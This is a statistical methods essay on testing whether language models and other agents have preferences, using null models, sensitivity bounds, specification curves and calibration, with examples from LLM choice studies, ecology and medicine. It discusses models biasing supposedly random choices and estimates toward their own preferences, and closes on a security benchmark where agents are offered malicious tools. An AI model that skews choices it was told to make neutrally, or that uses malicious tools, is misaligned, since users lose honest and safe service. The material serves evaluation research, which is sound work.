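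The null for tedium is better matched. Models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 10 or 20 temperatures. Wang and colleagues compared how often models chose the shorter version for tedious and creative tasks at the same output length. A general preference for short answers affects both kinds of task, so it cancels out. The match isn't perfect, because the prompts for two of the three creative tasks included example answers.

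### Models told to choose at random

Betley and colleagues base one of their nulls on an instruction to choose at random. They had models rate 100 leisure activities and separately asked them to choose "completely at random" between randomly paired activities for a group of friends who couldn't decide. A model that complied would choose each activity in about half of its pairs, whatever the model preferred.

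For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model chose it was 0.82. It fell to 0.53 when the model could look up the current time, and to 0.14 when it could flip a coin. The clock lowered the correlation less than the coin did because the model often decided what the time meant after seeing it. Claude Opus 4.7 did this too. It rated a hike up Mount Baldy far above a nightclub, and changed its rule between runs so that the hike won in both.

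With 100 activities, random choices would give a correlation between about −0.2 and 0.2 in 95% of experiments. The coin-flip result is therefore compatible with no bias, but the other two are not. Position bias is also an unlikely explanation, because a model that always picks the first option will choose liked and disliked activities equally often if the order is random. Models may instead pick what they think is best for the user, which is harder to rule out. Betley and colleagues found that stated preferences usually explained the choices better, but the two sets of ratings were too closely correlated to settle the question.

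In another experiment, coding agents picked the best of four answers, all written by the same model. Betley and colleagues had randomly labelled the answers with the names of four models, so agents with no preference among the names should choose each one 25% of the time, even if some answers are better than others. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose answers labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and answers labelled GPT-4o in 26%. In a separate test on general questions, the bias disappeared when the researchers told the agents to load only the questions and answers. This test is a check on the null, because agents that don't see the labels should choose each one 25% of the time.

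For numerical estimates, the researchers had to construct an even split. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. They then added a note that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. They set the threshold at the model's median answer without the note, so half of an unbiased model's estimates should fall on each side.

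Betley and colleagues also swapped the causes, which protects against a misplaced threshold. If 60% of unbiased estimates exceeded the threshold, 60% would favour the good cause in one version and 40% in the other, which averages to 50%. The share they observed ranged from 58% for GPT-5.6 to about 90% for the most biased models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

### Choosers with a position bias and no preference

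A recovery test for these designs needs at least two simulated choosers, one with only a position or layout bias and one with the same bias plus a small preference. The table shows how often a binomial test against a 50% null indicates a preference after 40 choices between X and Y. The biased choosers pick the first option 76% of the time when they have no preference.

| Simulated chooser | X always first | Random order |
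| --- | --- | --- |
| No position bias, no preference | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Position bias only | 92.2% | 3.8% |
| Position bias and twofold preference for X | 99.9% | 31.8% |
| Position bias and twofold preference for Y | 26.3%, nearly all for X | 31.8% |
| No position bias, twofold preference for X | 53.0% | 53.0% |

Randomizing the order fixes the false positives, but position bias still lowers power from 53.0% to 31.8%. Strongly position-biased models in the study by Wang and colleagues could therefore appear to have weaker preferences than they do. Running both choosers through the study's full analysis would show how well the fitted position term corrects for this.

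The random-choice test with leisure activities should be very sensitive. Each activity appeared in about 200 pairs. If a planted preference raised a model's selection rate by 1.5 percentage points for each standard deviation in an activity's rating, the correlation would be about 0.39 on average and would differ significantly from zero in roughly 98% of experiments. A simulation should also include a chooser that picks whatever is best for the user, to measure how often the analysis would attribute its choices to the model's own preference.

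For Hung's design, the chooser without preferences would have separate wording habits on each instrument. The experimenter could then add the same set of utilities to every instrument. If the variance of these utilities were a quarter of the variance from the habits, the true instrument share would fall from 100% to 80%. Repeated simulations would show how often the analysis detects this change.

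*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) had models move through a virtual environment with costs and rewards, and compared their behaviour with what they said about themselves. This design needs a different kind of simulated chooser, and the null has to include the layout, because layout alone affects where an agent spends its time. Suppose there are three rooms in a row, and on each turn an agent either stays or moves to an adjoining room, with every available option equally likely. It spends 43% of its time in the middle room and 29% in each end room. If it gives one end room 1.5 times the weight of each other room, its time there rises to 41%, which is still less than the 43% the middle room gets when the agent has no preference. The costs require a separate simulated chooser that avoids them but is indifferent between the rooms.

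Buchanan and Foster estimate risk aversion by dividing a model's response to risk by its response to return. An agent that chose only by position would respond to neither, so both estimates would be close to zero and their ratio could take almost any value. The simulation would need to check that the analysis first tests for a response to return, and does not report this agent's ratio as a risk preference.

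## How sensitive a result is to the null's assumptions

All these baselines assume something about how an agent without preferences would behave. A *sensitivity analysis* repeats the test under different assumptions to show which ones the conclusion depends on.

| Assumption | How to vary it | What an error does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which options were open | Add or remove options | Counting B options that the agent could not use creates false preferences for A and hides real ones for B |
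| How likely each option was without a preference | Make some options easier to reach | Underestimating how easy A was has the same two effects |
| Choices are independent | Let simulated agents repeat themselves or alternate | Repetition creates false preferences in both directions, while alternation hides weak preferences |
| What a shuffle holds fixed | Hold more or fewer features fixed | Fixing too little creates false preferences, and fixing too much hides real ones |

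**Open options.** Suppose an analyst of the four doors also counts a second B door that was locked. The null falls from 75% to 60%, and an agent with no preference appears to prefer A in 44% of runs of 40 choices. If the second B door was open and the analyst overlooked it, the agent appears to prefer B in 43% of runs. (Cut-offs from here on leave at most 2.5% in each tail, the stricter convention from the first section.)

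Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, tested such mistakes in grid worlds where they had set the rewards themselves. A simulated human took the best route it had considered, and a robot inferred the human's reward from that route but was wrong about which other routes the human had considered. The robot tended to become overconfident when it assumed too few routes and underconfident when it assumed too many. The worst errors came when the robot left out some routes the human had considered and included others the human had not, with the best route among those it wrongly included. In the most extreme case, the robot inferred the opposite of the true reward.

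AI agents that search the web assemble their own options, which makes this assumption harder to check. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) therefore measures preferences for sources only among items that satisfy the user's request equally well, and controls for each item's position.

**Likelihood without a preference.** Position bias can change how likely an agent with no preference is to pick a given option, and can do so more in some comparisons than in others. In *When Specifications Conflict* (2026), language models picked the second of two specifications 51–55% of the time in five comparisons and 68% in a sixth. A 50% null would be badly wrong for the sixth unless the order was balanced.

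**Independence.** If an agent picks doors at random but uses each one twice in a row, its 40 choices contain only 20 decisions, and the false-positive rate rises from 2.8% to 13.2%. Agents that see each other's choices are not independent either. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) warns that even a small position bias could lead a whole group to settle on whatever was at the top of the list early on. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that even a single model's repeated choices mix several rankings. If one ranking lasts for a whole conversation, the choices in that conversation are correlated.

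Ecologists test whether competition keeps species apart by comparing a table of which species live on which islands with shuffled versions of it. In *Null Model Analysis of Species Co-occurrence Patterns*, Gotelli (2000) tested nine nulls on random data modelled on 17 finch species and 19 West Indian islands. The nulls differ in how they treat the number of islands per species and the number of species per island. He allowed 5% in each tail, so a sound test would give false positives 10% of the time.

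| Islands per species | Species per island ignored | Matched on average | Held fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored | 49% | 43% | 70% |
| Matched on average | 43% | 40% | 57% |
| Held fixed | 6% | 14% | 6% |

Most of the difference between the nulls' results comes from whether they fix the number of islands per species, as the bottom row does. Three of his four recipes for random data also kept those totals, which gave the bottom row an advantage. In the real data, 91 pairs of finch species never shared an island, which was significantly more than expected under the six nulls in the top two rows but not under the three in the bottom row.

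Critics objected that competition can drive species extinct, so fixing the totals might "smuggle in" the effect under test. To check whether the test would miss a real pattern, Gotelli started with a perfectly segregated table and gradually randomised it. With both totals fixed and the best of his four measures, the test kept detecting the pattern until he had rearranged about half the entries. EcoSim, the software that runs these nulls, includes even unsuitable ones because, according to its guide, systematically changing the assumptions helps researchers understand the pattern.

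### The tipping point for 36 choices in 40

Suppose three of the four doors lead to room A, and an agent enters A 36 times in 40. An agent that picked doors at random would enter A at least that often in 1.6% of runs. This is below the 2.5% threshold, so the result is significant. The *tipping point* is the null rate of entering A at which this probability reaches 2.5%. Here it is 76.3%, the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval for the agent's own rate.

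A null of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, and a null of 76.3% means odds of about 3.23 to 1. An error of only about 8% in the assumed odds would therefore remove the finding. Such an error would occur if each A door were 8% easier to reach than the B door.

| Entries into A | Tipping point | Odds at the tipping point | Factor by which the assumed odds must be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36 of 40 | 76.3% | 3.2 to 1 | 1.08 |
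| 360 of 400 | 86.6% | 6.5 to 1 | 2.16 |
| 90% of unlimited choices | 90% | 9 to 1 | 3 |

With ten times the data, the finding would remain significant under much larger errors in the null, because chance would explain little of the gap between 75% and 90%. But however long the agent is watched, an error of more than a factor of 3 in the null's odds would remove the finding, because the odds are 3 to 1 at 75% and 9 to 1 at 90%. The limit is lower for weaker preferences. An agent that enters A 320 times in 400 also differs significantly from 75%, but an error of 4% in the null's odds removes that finding, and an error of more than a third would remove it even with unlimited data at the same rate.

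If the null is wrong, more data raises the false-positive rate, as it did in the first section. When each A door is really 1.5 times as easy to reach as the B door, the rate is 12.4% with 40 choices and about 90% with 400. For the agent that uses each door twice, the rate is 13.2% with 40 choices but levels off at about 17% as choices increase.

### Rosenbaum's bounds

Medical statisticians faced the same problem with smoking when R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might lead people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. *Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023) describes the reply associated with Jerome Cornfield, which is that if smoking were harmless, the hidden cause would have to be at least as strongly linked to smoking as smoking is to lung cancer.

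Paul Rosenbaum turned this question into a general method for matched pairs. His method assumes that a hidden influence could make one member's odds of smoking up to Γ times the other's. If smoking has no effect and exactly one member of a pair dies of lung cancer, the chance that the smoker is the one who dies is at most Γ/(1 + Γ). *Protocols for Observational Studies* (Small, 2024) uses the example of a study with 122 such pairs, in which the smoker was the one who died in 110.

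| Γ | Highest null share | Worst-case p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | below 0.0001 |
| 3 | 75% | below 0.0001 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.0036 |
| 5 | 83.3% | 0.03 |
| 6 | 85.7% | 0.10 |

A hidden influence that multiplied the odds of smoking by five could not explain the result, but one that multiplied them by six might.

This is the tipping-point calculation with starting odds of 1 to 1. For the doors, Γ is the largest factor by which an unmodelled constraint can favour an A door over the B door, and the highest null share is 3Γ/(3Γ + 1). The last column of the tipping-point table therefore lists values of Γ. For the fox that ignored habitat, the pull of its den multiplied the odds of stepping into forest by five, so a finding that tipped at Γ = 3 could not have ruled out the den as the explanation.

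A habit can also count as a constraint. The agent in the first section that repeated its last door half the time had odds of 7 to 1 of entering A again after just entering it. A Γ of 7/3 is enough to cover the false preferences for A that this habit causes, but covering false preferences for B requires a Γ of 5.

*Food choice mimicry on a large university campus* also applies the method to everyday choices, testing whether people's purchases resemble those of the person they are with. The conclusion changes at a Γ of 1.43 for pastries bought with a breakfast drink, but only at 7.22 for condiments bought with lunch.

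These bounds are deliberately pessimistic. In *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies*, Lin, Fogarty and Xu (2026) point out that in the worst case for smoking, everyone who died in those pairs carried the gene and none of their partners did. Real genetic links are much weaker. When they required each person's chance of carrying the gene to be between 10% and 90%, the tipping value rose from 5.6 to 14.5. Similarly, the bound for the doors assumes that the constraint favours A on every choice. If it acts on a random half of them, the tipping value for 360 entries in 400 rises from 2.16 to about 19.

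Small describes another way to interpret Γ, by splitting it into the influence's link with smoking, Λ, and its link with death, Δ:

Γ = (ΛΔ + 1)/(Λ + Δ).

A gene that multiplied the odds of each by 9.9 would correspond to Γ = 5. For an agent, the similar distinction is between how strongly a constraint moves it and how often it moves the agent towards A. For example, an animal's den has little effect on an estimate of its preference for forest if its way home crosses forest and meadow equally.

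### Reporting every defensible null

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) introduced *specification-curve analysis*, which can be used when several assumptions are uncertain. Researchers list every reasonable combination of analytic choices, plot the estimates in order of size with the choices behind each one marked underneath, and test the whole set jointly.

Simonsohn and colleagues give the example of a disputed claim that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. They identified 1,728 reasonable analyses, which differed in, for example, which storms they excluded and how they measured femininity. The estimated effect of a more feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates had the predicted sign, but only 37 were significant in that direction. If names had no effect and each two-sided test had a 5% error rate, an average of about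 43 would be significant in that direction by chance. To test all the analyses jointly, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the hurricanes and repeated all 1,728 analyses on each shuffled dataset, which accounts for the overlap between analyses.

A small sensitivity analysis for the agent that entered A doors 36 times in 40 could vary how easy the A doors are to enter and how independent the agent's choices are. The last two columns give the probability that an agent without a preference would enter A doors at least 36 times. The result is significant only if this probability is at most 2.5%.

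| Ease of each A door (B door = 1) | Estimated weight on A | 40 independent choices | 20 decisions, each used twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| 1.1 | 2.7 | 2.9% | 12.3% |

The estimated preference is close to threefold under all six specifications but significant under only two. Significance depends most on the independence assumption, so the researcher would learn more by checking the record for repeated doors than by measuring the doors more precisely.

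Counting the significant results is a poor way to summarise a larger specification curve. In *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), 198 of 200 estimates are negative, but the analysis does not count those with p below 0.05 because the specifications depend so heavily on each other. *Specification analysis for technology use and teenager well-being* (2022) argues that the joint test on the median estimate can lead to invalid conclusions. Large curves are also hard to read, and each extra two-way choice doubles the number of specifications. In *IPMAN* (2026), it is difficult to match estimates to their specifications even with 144 of them.

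For language models, the curve should also cover the wording of the prompt. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) plots how a preference varies across prompts, and for some features, certain prompts reverse it. Translation also affects choices. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) repeated 18 forced-choice dilemmas in English. Choice rates moved by about 20 percentage points on average, and each model's majority choice flipped on two to six dilemmas.

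### Nulls against planted strengths

A specification curve shows how much a result changes with the choice of null, but not how often each null leads to a wrong answer. Planted agents, whose preferences are known, can be used to measure those error rates, particularly if some of them are in an environment that violates the null's assumptions.

The table does this for 40 choices among the four doors. The first null treats the doors as equally easy to reach, and the second treats each A door as 1.5 times as easy to reach as the B door. The last column uses Rosenbaum's approach with Γ = 1.5, counting a preference only if the result is significant under every null from 66.7% to 81.8%. Each cell gives the false-positive rate for agents without a preference or the false-negative rate for agents with one. A preference reported in the wrong direction counts as a false negative.

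| Agent and world | Null of 75% | Null of 81.8% | Every null from 66.7% to 81.8% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No preference, equal doors | 2.8% | 18.0% | 0.2% |
| No preference, A doors 1.5 times as easy | 12.4% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| No preference, equal doors, each used twice | 13.2% | 23.9% | 3.8% |
| Twofold preference for A, equal doors | 69.4% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| Fourfold preference for A, equal doors | 19.1% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
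| Twofold preference for A, A doors 1.5 times as easy | 37.1% | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| Twofold preference for B, A doors 1.5 times as easy | 92.2% | 53.5% | 99.1% |

When the A doors are easier, the null of 75% fails in the same way as the naive null in the first section: it appears to detect more preferences for A and misses most preferences for B. Correcting for a difference between the doors when they are actually equal also causes errors. The second null then gives false positives in 18.0% of runs, nearly all for B.

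Requiring significance across the whole range keeps false positives below 5% in all three rows, but it misses most fourfold preferences. It succeeds with the agent that uses each door twice partly by luck, because no finite Γ covers a choice that is certain to repeat the last one.

More choices recover some of the lost power. With equal doors, the range test detects a twofold preference for A in 6% of runs with 40 choices, about 53% with 400, and nearly all with 4,000. It would almost never detect a 1.4-fold preference, however many choices the agent made, because a constraint within the allowed range could explain it.

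Statisticians call this boundary the *design sensitivity*. *Design Sensitivity and Its Implications for Weighted Observational Studies* (2023) defines it for a favourable case with a real effect and no hidden bias, which is the same as planting a preference in a world that satisfies the null's assumptions. As the sample grows, power approaches 100% for any Γ below the design sensitivity and zero for any Γ above it. In the case of the doors, the design sensitivity for a preference for A equals the planted weight. In other designs, it also depends on the test. *Matching for balance, pairing for heterogeneity in an observational study* (2014) gives a planted effect whose design sensitivity is 3.2 with a common rank test and 3.6 with another statistic. At Γ = 3.4, a large enough study would almost never detect that effect with the rank test but almost always would with the other statistic. But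 *An exact adaptive test with superior design sensitivity in an observational study* (2012) notes that small effects are always sensitive to small hidden biases.

### Who decides which nulls are defensible

Researchers still have to choose which nulls go into the table, and that choice can determine the result. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) warn in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* that including poor options can hide a real effect. If an analysis involves five two-way decisions and one option is better in each, only one of the 32 combinations (3%) uses the better option every time. A researcher who wanted a particular result could add implausible constraints until the finding of a preference disappeared, or leave out plausible ones to preserve it.

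Outside review may not narrow the range much. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI analysts studied a question about immigration and welfare. Some were told to favour one side, some the other and some neither. Together they produced 4,392 specifications that passed an independent review of their methods.

Simonsohn and colleagues accept that competent researchers will disagree about the right set of analyses. They argue that publishing the whole curve shows whether two researchers disagree about which analyses are valid or have merely reported different results from similar sets. Del Giudice and Gangestad suggest that researchers first sort the decisions, then vary the options that are equivalent, drop those that are clearly worse, and treat the analysis as exploratory where they cannot tell.

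Planted agents can help with the sorting. If both sides accept that a simulated world is realistic, and a null gives false positives for half of the agents in it that have no preference, neither side has much reason to keep that null. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used a related check, called a placebo check, which looks for an effect where there should be none. It reanalysed ten papers, and for one of them, several specifications supported the published finding but only one of those passed the placebo check.

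People can still disagree about which simulated worlds are realistic. Researchers can settle some of these disputes by measuring, for example, how long an agent takes to reach each door. When nobody agrees on a range, a researcher can still calculate the tipping point. She can report that an 8% difference between the doors would remove the finding, and readers who know the building can judge whether the difference is that large.

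## Turning measured departures into preference strengths

Even with a sound null, raw shares are a poor measure of preference strength. The table shows an agent that gives each A door twice the weight of each B door, in three buildings with different numbers of doors.

| A doors and B doors | Share for A without a preference | Share for A with a twofold weight | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
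| 1 and 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 3 and 1 | 75% | 85.7% | 10.7 |
| 9 and 1 | 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

An analyst who compared the changes would conclude that the agent likes A more than three times as much in the first building as in the third. Dividing the shares doesn't fix this, because the ratios also differ between buildings (1.33, 1.14 and 1.05).

### Choice weights

Suppose an agent without a preference enters A with probability q, and a preference multiplies the weight of every A option by w. The agent then enters A with probability

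p = wq/(wq + 1 − q).

Dividing p by 1 − p cancels the denominator and leaves p/(1 − p) = w × q/(1 − q). The preference therefore multiplies the odds of entering A by w, whatever the null odds are. Taking logs gives

log w = log[p/(1 − p)] − log[q/(1 − q)].

The odds double in all three buildings, from 1 to 2, from 3 to 6 and from 9 to 18, so the weight is 2 each time and its natural log is 0.69. An agent with no preference has a log weight of zero, and equally strong preferences for A and B have log weights that differ only in sign.

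The strength is the same in all three buildings, but it is harder to measure in the third. With n independent choices, the standard error of the log weight is roughly 1/√(np(1 − p)). For 40 choices it is 0.34, 0.45 and 0.71, so the third building needs about 4.5 times as many choices as the first for the same precision. In 11.5% of 40-choice runs in the third building, the agent never enters B, so the estimated weight is infinite.

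The formula fails when options are close substitutes. Suppose an agent first chooses a room, giving A twice the weight of B, and then takes any door that leads there. It enters A two thirds of the time however many doors A has, because extra A doors only divide the same choices among more doors. With nulls of 75% and 90%, the formula returns weights of 0.67 and 0.22, which look like a preference for B. The nulls are wrong for this agent, since an indifferent agent that chooses rooms first would enter A half the time. An experimenter can check for this by locking some of the A doors and seeing whether the estimated weight changes.

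Noisy choice also distorts the estimates. If the agent picks a door at random on 20% of its choices, a twofold weight is estimated as 1.73, 1.70 and 1.68 in the three buildings, which is too low but nearly constant. A tenfold weight is estimated as 4.8, 4.1 and 3.7, so one preference again appears to have three strengths.

### Careful agents with weak preferences

Random slips are one kind of noise, and low precision is another. As in the social dilemmas, low precision looks the same as a weak preference unless something fixes the scale.

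Suppose room A is worth one coin to a careful agent, and each coin of value adds 0.69 to a room's log weight. To a careless agent, A is worth four coins, but each coin adds only 0.17. Both agents give A a log weight of 0.69 and enter it on 85.7% of choices when there are three A doors and one B door.

The experimenter can tell the two agents apart by putting two coins behind the B door. The careful agent then enters A 60% of the time and the careless one 81%. One coin is enough to bring the careful agent back to the null of 75%, while the careless one needs four. These coin counts measure preference separately from precision, but only relative to money. An agent that needs four coins may strongly prefer room A, or it may not care much for coins.

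### Reading a calibration curve

When an analysis has several faults, it may be easier to measure their combined effect than to correct each one. To do so, the experimenter runs a recovery test over a range of planted strengths, including zero, and plots the strengths the analysis returns against the planted ones. This plot is a *calibration curve*, and a perfect analysis would put every point on the diagonal.

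Suppose an analyst applies the formula above to the four doors, using a null of 75%. The analyst doesn't know that each A door is 1.2 times as easy to reach as the B door, or that the agents ignore their preferences on 20% of choices. With unlimited data, the analysis returns these values.

| Planted weight on A | Returned weight | Planted log weight | Returned log weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
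| 0.25 | 0.38 | −1.39 | −0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | −0.69 | −0.39 |
| 1 (no preference) | 1.20 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 2.03 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 3.16 | 1.39 | 1.15 |
| 8 | 4.41 | 2.08 | 1.48 |

The row for no preference gives the *bias*, which is 0.18 on the log scale and comes from the easier doors. *Compression* appears as a slope below one, so going from a fourfold to an eightfold weight adds 0.69 to the planted strength but only 0.33 to the returned strength. The returned weight never exceeds 7.3, however strong the preference.

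At a twofold weight, the two errors almost cancel. An experimenter who planted only that strength would recover an estimate of 2.03 and conclude that the analysis works.

The scatter of individual runs around the curve determines the *smallest detectable strength*, commonly defined as the weakest planted preference that the analysis detects in 80% of runs, with a cut-off that flags at most 5% of no-preference agents. For the four doors with a correct null and no slips, 40 choices can detect a weight of about 3.9 in favour of A, or about 2.8 in favour of B, since the share for A has more room to fall than to rise. With 400 choices, the figure for A drops to about 1.4. (Hjertstrand's failure rates for partly random consumers can be read in the same way.) The bias at zero must be removed first, however, because with 400 choices the faulty analysis above would flag about 30% of agents with no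 preference.

### Correcting an estimate

An analyst can also read the curve backwards to correct a measured weight. If a real agent makes 400 choices and the analysis returns a weight of 3.16, the corrected weight is 4.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. The 95% interval around the returned weight runs from 2.3 to 4.4, but reading both ends off the curve widens it to 2.3 to 8.0. The curve is so flat at the top that a small error in the returned weight becomes a large error in the corrected one. An analyst who moved the estimate to 4 but kept the old interval would greatly overstate its precision. For the compressed money weights in the social dilemmas, an error of 0.01 in an estimate between the targets of 1/3 and 1/2 would grow to about 0.13 after correction.

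The curve is also uncertain. Simulating more agents reduces the sampling error in each point, but the curve's shape depends on how the experimenter built the agents. If the planted agents ignored their preferences on 10% of choices instead of 20%, the same returned weight of 3.16 would correspond to a true weight of 3.1, and at 30% it would correspond to 6.2. Unless the analyst has other evidence about how often the real agent ignores its preferences, the reported interval should cover the true weights implied by all of these curves.

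### Empirical calibration in medicine

Medical researchers who work from health records can calibrate their estimates on real patients. They study whether a drug causes some outcome, but the people who take it differ from those who don't, and adjusting for the recorded differences may leave some bias. In *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies*, Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues (2018) used effects of known size to estimate the remaining bias.

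1. Choose about 50 outcomes that the drug almost certainly doesn't cause, called *negative controls*. For a comparison of two blood thinners, dabigatran and warfarin, one of these was ingrowing nails.
2. Make *positive controls* by adding simulated cases among patients on the drug until the risk is 1.5, 2 or 4 times as high. Draw the new cases according to each patient's predicted risk, so that they have the same links with recorded patient characteristics as the real cases.
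3. Run the study's analysis unchanged on all the controls.
4. Fit a model of the errors. If θ is the true log effect, the estimated log effect has mean a + bθ, and its systematic error varies between controls with standard deviation exp(c + dθ). Sampling error comes on top.
5. For the effect of interest, keep every value of θ under which the estimate would not be surprising. These values form the calibrated confidence interval.

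Here a is the bias and b is the slope of the calibration curve, so an unbiased study has a = 0 and b = 1. (The paper's printed equation appears to count θ twice, but its fitted values match this version.) In one replication, the estimates for ingrowing nails were 0.89, 1.33, 1.75 and 3.30 when the true ratios were 1, 1.5, 2 and 4.

Schuemie and colleagues replicated four published studies of bleeding in the stomach and gut, two on blood thinners and two on antidepressants. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. The table shows how often the intervals for the controls actually did.

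| Study design | No effect, before | No effect, after | Fourfold effect, before | Fourfold effect, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood thinners, no adjustment | 47% | 98% | 22% | 98% |
| Blood thinners, matched patients | 88% | 94% | 84% | 96% |
| Antidepressants, cases against controls | 30% | 96% | 6% | 91% |
| Antidepressants, patients against themselves | 60% | 92% | 38% | 94% |

Good coverage is weaker evidence when it is measured on the same controls used to fit the error model. Schuemie and colleagues therefore also held out each negative control in turn, along with the positive controls made from it, and calibrated them with a model fitted to the rest. Coverage was still close to 95%.

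Calibration widens the intervals. For the third study, a was 0.32, b was 0.95, and the systematic error had a standard deviation of about 0.18. Suppose that study had estimated a doubling of risk, with an ordinary interval from 1.81 to 2.21. By my calculation, the calibrated estimate would be 1.48, with an interval from 1.00 to 2.16.

Correcting a p-value needs only the negative controls. If their errors have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the new estimate has standard error s, the test statistic is

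(estimate − μ)/√(σ² + s²),

as *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* sets out. More patients reduce s but not σ, so some effects stay undetectable in any sample. Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues (2016), in *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, give an unadjusted comparison of two painkillers in which no estimated ratio between 0.6 and 2.1 could ever be significant. Matching similar patients removed most of the bias, and calibration then cost very little.

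*Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* shows how much results can depend on calibration. Before calibration, 10 of its 22 negative controls were significant at a threshold of 0.625%, when a sound analysis would produce 0.14 significant controls on average. After calibration, none of the controls was significant, and neither were any of the eight skin diseases under study.

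### When the known effects are unlike the unknown one

The main objection is that the controls may not have the same bias as the effect of interest. *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2016) tested the method's error rates in simulated studies. In one, the negative controls had an average odds ratio of 3 while the effect of interest was nearly unbiased, so calibration overcorrected the estimate.

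Schuemie and colleagues replied that real negative controls vary much more than these, and that nobody would continue a study whose controls all came out near 3. They also pointed to their leave-one-out results, but conceded that these show only that the controls can calibrate each other. In response to the complaint that calibration misses more real effects, they blamed the biased design. A researcher who worries mainly about missing real effects can raise the significance threshold and still know the approximate false-positive rate.

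Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, measured how much the choice of controls matters. They simulated 500 datasets of 50,000 patients for each scenario and calibrated with five negative controls. When a hidden influence biased the effect of interest, the share of ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true effect (their coverage) was only 31%. Calibration raised coverage to 79% if the influence affected the controls equally, to 91% if it affected them to varying degrees, and to only 36% if it didn't affect them. In one scenario, where the analysis left out an interaction between two influences, calibration lowered coverage from 96% to 87%.

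Schuemie and colleagues acknowledge that the cases added to create synthetic positives preserve only the influences that researchers have measured. The positives may therefore contain less hidden bias than real effects do, and the calibrated intervals may be too narrow. They argue that correcting for the error they can estimate is better than ignoring all of it. I find that a persuasive reason to calibrate, but I would not trust the calibrated intervals to contain the true effect 95% of the time.

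*Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies* used a simpler way of making positives, shifting each negative control's own estimate by the target effect. This has the opposite problem, because each positive has exactly the same error as its negative control, so the calibration curve has a slope of one by construction. The curve could not reveal compression even if the study halved every real effect.

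Some negative controls may have real effects. *The Fine Art of Tolerance* (Zhang, 2025) allows for this by fitting a mixture of two distributions to the controls instead of a single distribution. In simulations, this method detected real effects more often than the usual method.

### Identical agents and planted effects

*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) used null comparisons and planted effects to check a security benchmark for language-model agents. The benchmark offers an agent a malicious tool in each of 400 cases and records the percentage of attacks that succeed. Developers judge a defence by how far it lowers that percentage. But some agents favour whichever tool is listed first, and a random seed in the benchmark's software determines the order.

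For the null comparisons, Bounite and Iklassov ran identical undefended agents under different seeds. They compared pairs of runs with *McNemar's test*, which checks whether the cases where two runs disagree split evenly. The difference was significant in 3 of 52 pairs, or 5.8%, which is close to the nominal 5%. But even if the pairs were independent, this result would be compatible with any true rate from about 1% to 16%, and they are not independent because they share runs.

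The variation in success rate between seeds was more informative. Its variance was 1.7 times what independent cases would produce, because one seed sets the order for every case. When the researchers gave each case its own random order, the ratio fell to 0.9.

They then planted effects in 12 undefended runs with these separate random orders. In each of 2,000 replicates, they randomly split the runs into two equal groups, chose a random set of attacks, and made them fail in every run of one group, as if it had a defence of known strength. A *randomization test* compared the difference between the group averages with the differences from every other equal split of the same runs. The table shows how often each test detected an effect for Llama-3.1-8B, the agent most sensitive to tool order.

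| Planted drop in successful attacks | One run per group, McNemar's test | Four runs per group, randomization test | Six runs per group, randomization test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0% | 2.1% | 4.5% |
| 1 point | 4.8% | 10.0% | 21.2% |
| 2 points | 12.8% | 27.6% | 74.5% |
| 3 points | 29.5% | 65.0% | 100% |
| 5 points | 69.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 points | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The smallest effect detectable in 80% of replicates is therefore between 5 and 10 points with single runs, between 3 and 5 with four runs per group, and between 2 and 3 with six. Four runs per group do worse than six partly because there are only 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four, so a result reaches the 5% level only if every run in one group scores below every run in the other.

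These drops are in percentage points, so they are not preference strengths either. Llama's attack success rate averaged 38.1% over the 12 runs, and a 3-point drop from that rate cuts the odds of a successful attack by 12%. The same drop cuts the odds by 18% for Qwen3.5-9B, whose rate was about 20%.

Bounite and Iklassov repeated the experiment with single runs in the benchmark's own seed-dependent order. With no planted effect, McNemar's test indicated an effect in 22.3% of replicates for Llama and 17.3% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. They warn that rates without a planted effect don't estimate a test's false-positive rate, because every replicate reuses the same few runs.

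Llama had five seeds, which make ten possible pairs, and Mistral had four, which make six. If two of Llama's pairs and one of Mistral's happened to differ significantly, drawing pairs at random would give false reports about 20% of the time for Llama and 17% for Mistral. Those three pairs would also account for all the significant results among the 52. More replicates would only measure more precisely how often one of those three pairs is drawn.

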